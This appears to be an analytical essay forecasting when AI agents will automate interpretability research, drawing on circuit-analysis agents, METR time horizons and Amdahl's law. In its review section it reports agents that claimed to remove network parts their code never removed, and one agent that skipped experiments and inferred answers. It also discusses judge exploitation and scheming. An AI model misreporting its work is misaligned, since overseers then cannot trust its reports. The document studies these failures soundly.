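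It also helps to plot rival methods while they are still worse than the present one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft became faster and flew further each year without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919 their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed for the crossing, and the record speed immediately rose about fourfold.

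Grace thinks someone could have predicted a later jump of this kind, from bombers to intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile must reach about 7,000 knots to travel between continents, and rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds. Anyone following both trends could have seen that the first missile to cross an ocean would break the record by a wide margin. The equivalent for circuits is to record how well automated methods perform each year, even while no team would choose them over a trained researcher.

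### How methods have replaced one another

In a 1986 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson examined technological breaks in the airline, cement and minicomputer industries. They defined a break as an advance so large that no improvement in scale, efficiency or design could make the old technology competitive again. They distinguished breaks that build on a firm's existing skills from those that make these skills obsolete.

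That distinction matters for an experience curve because a team whose skills become obsolete has to start again at the first unit. Early doublings come quickly, which reduces this handicap. Suppose the invented team, at 40 hours per circuit after 75 circuits, tries a new method that takes 60 hours for the first one. If the new method also improves by 20% per doubling, it will take about 15 hours by its 75th circuit. Another 75 circuits by the old method would only have reduced the time to 32 hours. Comparing the new method's first few circuits with the old method's 40 hours would have wrongly favoured the old method.

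Many accounts of innovation describe each method's progress as an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method approaches its limits. In 1986, John Muth proposed that progress slows because people search a fixed set of possibilities for improvements, and fewer good ones remain as they find them. According to Basnet and Magee, Muth argued that data on fixed designs level off in this way. If circuit tracing does the same, a constant 20% improvement per doubling will be too optimistic an assumption.

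The evidence against S-curves comes mainly from studies that track how well a function is performed, rather than individual methods. Magee and colleagues followed 28 technological domains across successive designs and found roughly exponential improvement, at rates from 3% to 65% a year. Individual methods may well level off while performance keeps improving, because people replace them.

Supposed limits are also unreliable. According to Grace, physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity (electrical conduction without resistance) at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of material that reached about that temperature, and a year later a similar one passed 90 degrees. Attribution graphs also seem to have a limit in their error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that features fail to capture. A forecaster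 who puts the ceiling of an S-curve there is assuming that nobody will find a way past it.

### The base rate of jumps

The largest survey of sudden technological progress here is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the organisation last substantially updated in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the old trend it put progress. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in 5 years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years.

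The researchers examined 38 trends, including the speed of Atlantic crossings, the height of buildings and the power of explosives. They found jumps of at least 10 years' progress in 20 trends (53%), and jumps of at least 100 years' progress that clearly departed from the earlier trend in 12 (32%). They describe these results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because they chose trends that looked likely to contain them.

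These percentages cover whole histories, some thousands of years long, but a forecaster needs the chance of a jump within a particular decade. AI Impacts gives an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, which implies about a 1% chance in ten years. It also reports that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which would imply about a 13% chance in ten years for a series with one new data point a year. Neither estimate is obviously the right one to use, and both come from trends selected for jumpiness.

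Measuring jumps in years creates a further problem, because the size of a jump then depends on how fast the cost was already falling. When a cost falls by 1% a year, a ten-year jump lowers it by only about 10%. The invented team's hours per circuit fall by 16% a year, so a ten-year jump would divide them by about six, and a hundred-year jump would divide them by more than 50 million. The survey's rate for large jumps is therefore almost no help in forecasting hours per circuit. Its ten-year jumps are closer to the size of change that matters here.

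The type of measure also matters. Grace reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. People can build one enormous ship at a loss, but they can't lower the normal cost of shipping that way. This may partly explain why Farmer and Lafond, who mostly studied costs over a few decades, found trends they could extrapolate. Hours per circuit, like a production cost, measures what it takes to produce one unit, so their results are probably the better guide to it.

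Faster progress often follows a jump. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest known temperature for superconductivity went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees hours per circuit drop suddenly should refit the trend from that point rather than assume the old rate will resume from a lower level.

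The survey includes two measures of AI performance, image recognition and chess, and neither jumped by as much as ten years of progress. The base rate implies a low chance that any particular method will be replaced within a decade, but people did the inventing in all 38 trends, so it doesn't include the effect of AI systems that do part of the research themselves. A forecaster who expects an early change of method in interpretability needs evidence from the work itself, starting with the stages that AI can already do.

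## Finding which stages are already automated

Explaining a circuit involves choosing a behaviour, locating the circuit behind it, working out what each part does, testing the explanation and reviewing the result. Programs have searched for circuits in small models since 2023, and AI agents now attempt most of the later steps, with uneven results.

| Stage | What a researcher does by hand | State of automation in late 2026 |
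|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | Picks something worth explaining, writes prompts that produce it and decides how to measure it | Mostly human, though agents can write extra prompts |
| Locate the circuit | Switches off connections and reruns the model | Almost fully automated in small models |
| Explain the parts | Studies activations and guesses each part's role | Agents usually get the general role right, but often not the details |
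| Test the explanation | Changes a part and compares the result with a prediction | Agents write and run tests, many of them incomplete or broken |
| Review the result | Checks the code, the evidence and the reasoning | Agents find errors that people miss, but someone has to check the agents |

### Choosing a behaviour and locating its circuit

In one much-studied behaviour, a language model should complete the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". To find the circuit behind this behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, a researcher writes clean prompts like this one and corrupted versions in which a different name changes the answer. The researcher then runs the model on a clean prompt but replaces one connection's value with its value from the corrupted run. If the model still answers "John", the circuit probably doesn't need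 that connection. Researchers call this activation patching. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its attention heads and layers of neurons, far too many to patch by hand.

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC. It tests each connection in turn and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output. Attribution patching, a faster alternative, estimates the effect of every connection from a few passes through the model.

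Both methods start afresh for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single agent on 12 behaviours so that it could reuse what it had learned. The agent removes connections in batches and earns a reward for leaving a small circuit that still behaves like the full model. Khadka measures this by a faithfulness score:

*f* = 1 − *D* / *D*₀

Here *D* is the gap between the circuit's next-token probabilities and the full model's, and *D*₀ is the gap when every connection is cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

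Khadka then tried the agent on seven behaviours it had not trained on. For six of them, earlier researchers had identified 44 important parts in total, and the agent's circuits contained 42. This overlap is less impressive because each circuit had several hundred connections, and GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and neuron layers. ACDC found smaller circuits than the agent on nine of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. For the John-and-Mary behaviour, ACDC kept 211 connections after about 12,000 runs of the model, while the trained agent kept 1,123 after about 2,500 runs, not counting the roughly 600,000 used to train it.

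These methods all use computer time and very little researcher time, so a better one would not speed up the whole job much. For a forecaster, the choice between them matters much less than which models and behaviours they can handle. The trained agent works only on GPT-2 small, using a shortlist of 3,000 connections produced by attribution patching. Khadka left out one well-known behaviour, the completion of repeated patterns, because a faithful circuit for it needed a shortlist of about 16,000. Attribution graphs do the equivalent job in commercial models, with the gaps described earlier.

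In all these systems, a person had already chosen the behaviour and written the prompts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that automates a little of this work. A user names a topic, such as Spanish or explosives, and an agent looks for features that are more active on text about it. The user still has to think of the topic.

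### Explaining the parts

HYVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, begins where the search ends. It receives a located circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. One of the test models reads a list of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction so far that were "x". For "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HYVE works out the role of each part in a loop:

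1. **Observe.** The agent writes and runs code to record what the part does. In this model, it found that the output of one layer of neurons differed between "x" and other letters.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes a role that fits the observations, in this case that the layer detects "x".
3. **Validate.** It designs an intervention that could prove the hypothesis wrong. Here it swapped the layer's activations between "x" and other letters, and the fractions changed as if the letters themselves had been swapped. The agent can go through up to three hypotheses for each part.

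The 84 test circuits had 163 annotated parts and came from small models trained to follow known programs. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four different language models. They also tried three of those on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model from Meta.

| Model running HYVE | General role correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Whole task correct | Code ran without error | Llama parts correct, of 10 |
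|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Not tried |

The 79% figure is for choosing among five broad roles, such as "detects something" or "combines two signals". An agent that always chose the most common role would score 44%. The description score, which gives half marks for a partly correct account, is closer to what a user of the explanation needs, and no model reached 0.6 on it. The circuits also averaged only two parts each.

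Most of the failures occurred in validation, for reasons that differed between models. In a human-graded sample, the three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned weaker tests, though its code usually ran. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, which should become rarer as models get better at programming. Researchers were already using stronger models by November 2026. It is less clear how quickly test planning will improve.

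A correct answer does not show that the agent tested it. When Khan and colleagues removed HYVE's validation stage, accuracy on whole tasks fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It solved as many as HYVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the circuit in only 15 of them. In four of the others, it never loaded the model it was supposed to explain and inferred the task from the examples.

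The Llama result is encouraging but covers only one circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten parts correctly and the other two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on whole tasks in the small models but got seven of the ten Llama parts wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes. A forecaster can't assume that accuracy on small test circuits will carry over to a real model.

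Agents that label single features have a similar record. For each proposed label, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then revises the label if the results don't fit. It changed one label from expressions about technology to informal French, which actually activated the feature. A revised label ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model. But there were up to four revised labels for each original, so a random ranking could have put a revised one first about 80% of the time.

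### Answers the agent already knows

Khan and colleagues left the John-and-Mary circuit out of their benchmark because a language model might remember the published answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this does happen. They built a similar agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with six published circuit analyses, and the agent seemed competitive with the human researchers. But when they asked the model about the John-and-Mary circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed individual attention heads and their roles. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so nobody would have noticed that it remembered the circuit without asking.

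To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with scrambled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so the agent was not working from memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which may have been because the agent relied on memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

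They also compared the agent with a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments. The two did about equally well. The agent ran an average of 14 experiments for each part, including some sensible checks on new kinds of prompt, but a comparison of final answers doesn't measure the quality of those experiments.

The published answers are not always right either. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that gave a more accurate description would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label.

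### Reviewing the result

Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Tan's group found agents that reported removing parts of a network when their code had not removed them. In another case, an agent's "validation" only checked whether a part was on the list of parts the agent had started with.

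In response, the group built MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews other agents' research. It checks whether the code follows the stated plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result and whether the finding holds in new cases. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), the group's later paper, applied it to 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. The agent's judgements agreed with those of human experts, and it found 51 problems that human reviewers had overlooked. Agents can therefore do part of reviewing, and they probably should do the part that involves rerunning code, since people seldom have time for it. Judging whether a finding generalises is harder to automate because, as Tan points out, human reviewers disagree about what that means. Tan also says that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent.

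### What an automatic test can certify

A faithfulness score near 1 means that a circuit reproduces the model's output on the prompts tested. A large circuit can pass this test easily, so Khadka added two controls: removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail to produce it. A circuit that passes all three tests very probably contains the right parts of the model, but every label on those parts could still be wrong because none of the tests uses the labels.

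Testing a label requires a prediction. If a layer detects "x", swapping its activations between "x" and another letter should change the output in a particular way. A correct prediction rules out only the explanations that implied a different result. Suppose the test inputs contain only the letters a, c and x. A layer that detects "x" and a layer that detects any letter after m would give identical results. A computer can run this test thousands of times without revealing the problem. A person or an agent has to think of the rival explanation and try a letter such as p, which only the second layer would detect.

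Haklay and colleagues devised a test that needs neither labels nor published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The test measures the change in output for every pair of heads and scores how well an agent has grouped them. Human experts' groupings scored far better than random ones, and in four of five tasks the agent's higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the experts'. The test can show that two heads belong together, but not what they do.

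An explanation in words also covers inputs that nobody has run. An automatic test can confirm that the agent did the experiment it reported, that the result is repeatable and that the explanation made correct predictions on the inputs tried, but not that those inputs include the ones that matter, such as the rare prompt on which a model behaves dangerously. Circuits with known answers help to estimate how often an agent is wrong, but only on similar circuits, and the Llama case is a reason to be careful about which circuits count as similar.

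### The limit set by the slow stages

Suppose the hypothetical team spends 40 hours on each circuit: 4 to choose the behaviour and write the prompts, 8 to locate the circuit, 16 to explain the parts, 8 to test the explanation and 4 to review it. AI then makes some of these stages much faster and doesn't change the rest.

Let *p* be the share of the hours that AI speeds up and *s* the factor by which it does so (not the years until the switch, as *s* meant earlier). For every hour the work used to take, the untouched stages still take 1 − *p* hours and the others now take *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up of the whole:

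speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. If locating, explaining and testing all become 50 times faster, then *p* is 32/40, or 0.8, and the speed-up is

1 / (0.2 + 0.016) = 4.6

Automation cuts the three stages from 32 hours to 38 minutes, but the other 8 hours of work remain. Even if the three stages took no time, the team would work only five times faster.

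| Share of hours automated | Those hours 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

The first row shows what this team would gain from automating location alone. A tenfold speed-up, like the one in the opening example, would require AI to take over 92% of the hours and work at 50 times the old rate. If the speed-up after year 4 were 4.6 times instead of tenfold, the team with 1,200 circuits would finish after 5.7 years instead of 4.8.

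The formula assumes that the automated work is as good as the work it replaces and that the remaining stages take no longer than before, but neither is likely at first. If a quarter of the machine's explanations fail review and the team redoes those by hand, each circuit takes an average of 16.6 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.4. If the explanations all pass but take twice as long to review, because nobody on the team did the experiments, the speed-up is 3.2.

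Who does the reviewing also matters. In this team, review takes a tenth of the hours. If one person in ten does all of it and the others can't help, that person is already fully occupied, so automating everything else won't increase the number of finished circuits. The checking limit in the opening example, 300 explanations a year, works the same way.

### Approaches that would replace circuit analysis

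HYVE and MechRL keep the method and automate its stages. Three other approaches are meant to show what a network is doing without finding its circuits.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. One model they examined had learned to play a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the aim of the game and the word. They also found that training oracles on a wider variety of tasks made them better at answering questions unlike those in their training.

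Oracles are hard to evaluate because an activation carries much information about the text the model has just read. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. If a conversation is full of hints about leaves and bark, the oracle could say "tree" without detecting any secret. Researchers therefore can't yet tell from a correct answer whether an oracle has found something in the model's computation that a careful reader of the conversation would have missed.

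Natural language autoencoders do not need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

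Anthropic used them to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A circuit analysis might have found the same problem, but the researchers didn't need one.

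The descriptions also contain false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" and fed the change back into the model, its poem changed as intended only about half the time. They also used the method to detect when a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. They have no correct answers to check those readings against, so they can only show that such readings are more common in tests than in real use. A high reconstruction score does not establish that a description is accurate, because training on simple summaries of the preceding text already accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation. A description also covers the activations at only one layer, so it leaves out how the network computed them.

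The newest approach gives a language model the weights themselves. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, showed GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, and Astra identified the game the network played as Breakout. They also asked Astra to improve a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised the model's score on a standard test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

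*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) separates the well-measured results from the anecdotes. The edit did improve the model's performance in mathematics, but it did so by preventing the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space, and it added no mathematical ability. The evidence that Astra can read weights is much weaker. Astra correctly named four games and three shapes, but the layout of the inputs revealed a lot about the games. When given the weights of two language models, one trained to flatter its users, Astra failed to identify the flatterer in all four attempts.

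Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and added controls. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and it picked the flattering model in all six runs, which would happen by chance one time in 64. Safety work needs this sort of result. But when identifying training data, Claude fell back on likely guesses. It answered "English" in all 15 runs on three small language models, only one of which had been trained on English. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the same kind of error with image classifiers, where Claude mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite photographs for one trained on pictures of animals.

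Claude also repaired the Qwen model about as well as Astra had. Astra altered two layers inside the network, while Claude adjusted the final output, partly by making the model's choice of words more random. Kundu found that the extra randomness alone raised the score from 6.7% to about 21%. Since two quite different repairs worked, a successful repair doesn't show that the explanation given for it is correct.

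Size is another obstacle. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. In Kundu's tests, each weight took at least 2.6 tokens to print as text, so even the small Qwen model would take about two billion tokens. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) points out that Astra used code and repeated evaluation for larger models. Astra's most striking result is therefore closer to automated research like HYVE than to reading weights. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) set a harder test, in which models had to find an input that was leaking the answer into a network. The paper found no case in which a language model learned something from trained weights that a simple statistic would have missed.

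If one of these approaches let the hypothetical team skip locating and explaining, the team would save 24 of its 40 hours and work 2.5 times as fast. Testing would then probably take more than the current 8 hours, because none of the three approaches yet offers a reliable way to tell a true answer from one that is only plausible.

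## Estimating when the new method will arrive

The formula for the time left needs a switch date. Forecasters usually estimate this date from the length of tasks AI can do now, the length of tasks the new method requires, and how quickly AI is closing the gap.

Write *H*₀ for the current time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled human time, that AI completes at a stated success rate. Write *H*∗ for the horizon that the work requires and *D* for the time the horizon takes to double. Getting from *H*₀ to *H*∗ takes log₂(*H*∗/*H*₀) doublings, so the wait is

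*t* = *D* × log₂(*H*∗/*H*₀)

If AI can do two-hour tasks now, the work requires 64-hour tasks, and the length of task AI can do doubles every six months, the wait is five doublings, or two and a half years.

Because of the logarithm, an error in either horizon has a limited effect on the date. If the work actually requires 128 hours, the date moves by six months, the time for one doubling. An error in *D* affects every doubling. If each took nine months, the same five doublings would take three years and nine months.

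### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where *H*₀ and *D* come from. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do more than a hundred tasks, and for most of them it takes the average time of the people who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

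chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time a human takes to do the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *h* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

The horizon has been doubling faster over time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR released its newest measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about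 a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon itself. In May 2026 METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It also found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 110 days per doubling, that shift would move the forecast date by a little over four months.

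Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor can add more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models would have seemed to improve unusually quickly over the easier range, so a doubling time that includes that period may be too short for later forecasts.

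### The interpretability forecast

*Prospects for alignment automation* applies this method to open-ended interpretability research, meaning research that develops new approaches to interpretability. It estimates that this work requires a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours and that AI's horizon doubles every 100 to 250 days. From distributions over these values, it calculates a 66% interval of 2027 to 2030 for when AI will take over the whole research process, after a period of gradual automation.

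A forecaster can check the result by hand. In March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about one hour. Starting from there, the formula gives these waits:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 532 days | 1,330 days |
| 1,000 hours | 997 days | 2,491 days |

Counted from March 2025, the shortest wait for the new method ends in September 2026 and the longest in January 2032. The published interval is narrower because both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Middle values of 200 hours and 160 days give an arrival date of July 2028.

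The newest measurements give earlier dates. With a current horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 110 days, a 1,000-hour horizon is 4.6 doublings away and arrives in April 2028. That date moves about three months earlier if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and about three months later if each takes 10% longer.

However, AI has already reached a 40-hour time horizon. If that were enough for interpretability research, AI could now do the research by itself. This is unlikely because the agents that analyse circuits still make too many mistakes, even allowing for the somewhat older models they run on. Either the research requires a horizon well above 40 hours, or an hour of METR's tasks is easier for AI than an hour of research, and probably both are true.

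### What success rate is enough

A 50% success rate is convenient for measurement, but few people would accept it from a colleague. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong forum discussion, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.8, and extending the same curve gives a horizon of roughly half a minute at 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

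METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, a stricter standard delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. With GPT-5's curve and a doubling time of 110 days, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about nine months, and requiring 99% adds nearly two and a half years.

The success rate to require depends on whether anyone can recognise a failure. If a computer can check each answer, repeated attempts can help make up for a 50% success rate, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. Five independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, however, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so five attempts at a random task of this length would produce a success only about two-thirds of the time. Extra attempts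 don't help if nobody can tell which one worked, and interpretability agents are weakest at testing.

### Whether a long project can be split

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or AI agents could work on them at once. *Prospects for alignment automation* likewise notes that if researchers could have done parts of a project in parallel, only the longest sequential part should count towards *H*∗.

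A hypothetical team with 1,200 circuits to analyze would need 48,000 hours at 40 hours each. But the circuits are separate, so they can be worked on at the same time, and the longest stage of any one circuit takes 16 hours. Developing a new method is hard to divide in this way because researchers can seldom plan later experiments until they have seen the earlier results. AI may therefore be able to carry out the present method long before it can invent a better one.

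Suppose someone divides a 1,000-hour project into 25 pieces of 40 hours. If the pieces are independent, the required horizon falls to 40 hours and the estimated arrival date moves 17 months earlier. But if each piece builds on the last and nobody catches errors, each piece needs a 97% chance of success for the whole project to have an even chance. Dividing the project helps only to the extent that people or programs can check the work between pieces.

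### Whether benchmark tasks resemble research

METR's original tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and allow automatic scoring. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code would often be faster. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole. It expects time horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

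The November update included a few tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Designing an evaluation is fairly similar to inventing an interpretability method, because both require deciding what is worth measuring.

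### What the laboratories report about their own work

AI companies have begun to publish figures from everyday research, which should be a better guide than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

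Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the figures don't cover the work they keep for themselves. If they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% may also understate the improvement. Taken at face value, the rise implies that the horizon grew about 3.6-fold in seven months, assuming success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The horizon would then have doubled every 3.8 months, which is very close to METR's trend.

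The horizon itself is far shorter, though. A success rate just under half on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours, a sixteenth of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates predicted, so the doubling time for reliable work may be longer than 110 days.

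The choice of starting point changes the date by years, even if the doubling time is the same for all three:

| Current horizon, November 2026 | 40-hour horizon | 1,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | Now | April 2028 |
| 2.5 hours (OpenAI's research tasks, 50%) | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's research tasks, 80%) | January 2029 | June 2030 |

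If the horizon on real work doubles only every 250 days, the last date in the table becomes January 2035.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential evidence from the company to examine how much AI speeds up research there. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster who already uses the 110-day doubling time should not shorten it again because of this finding,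 since recent measurements already include much of the acceleration. The finding supports expecting a shorter doubling time only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

### The need for automatic checking

The forecast in *Prospects for alignment automation* depends on a computer being able to verify progress in interpretability. If it can, training can reward AI for better methods, much as it rewards correct programs and proofs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that AI's recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where work is easy to check, and warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

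The post proposes a set of about 25 prediction tasks to meet the condition. Each task should take a lot of work to solve by watching the model's behaviour, become easier with a better understanding of the model, and take little work to score. For example, an AI system might have to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most. Researchers can find the right answer once by brute force, then use it to score every new method.

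The post rules out another AI model as the judge, because training against a judge would teach the system to exploit the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This excludes some of the tasks that matter most for safety. Training could not directly reward the system for finding situations where a model behaves badly, because recognising bad behaviour usually takes a judge. A method that scores well on the permitted tasks might still fail to identify a model scheming towards a distant goal.

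Many other alignment questions don't meet the condition at all. To study corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down, researchers first have to make a loose idea precise, and they can't write down a measure of success until they have. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that alignment research contains many such "fuzzy" tasks and that automating them could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

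Some questions have a clear answer that nobody can safely check. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls these "unsafe to verify" tasks. For example, the most direct way to learn whether a powerful system would seize control is to give it the opportunity. The note suggests that a shortage of tasks with safe feedback may make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research.

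Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, doubts that researchers can keep fuzzy work separate from the rest. An agent that writes a large program makes dozens of judgement calls about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't check them all. Human scientists often catch one another's mistakes because they make different ones. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake. This objection applies to interpretability too, although prediction tasks with known answers would expose some errors.

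The 2027 to 2030 interval therefore applies only to research that can be scored in this way. It does not extend to corrigibility or power-seeking, because the formula has no reliable inputs for them. Even in interpretability, a new method would not complete the research. *Prospects for alignment automation* gives only a 5% chance that the automated research fully decompiles a network. Its most likely outcome, at 35%, is a generalised form of circuits or features that leaves part of the network's performance unexplained.

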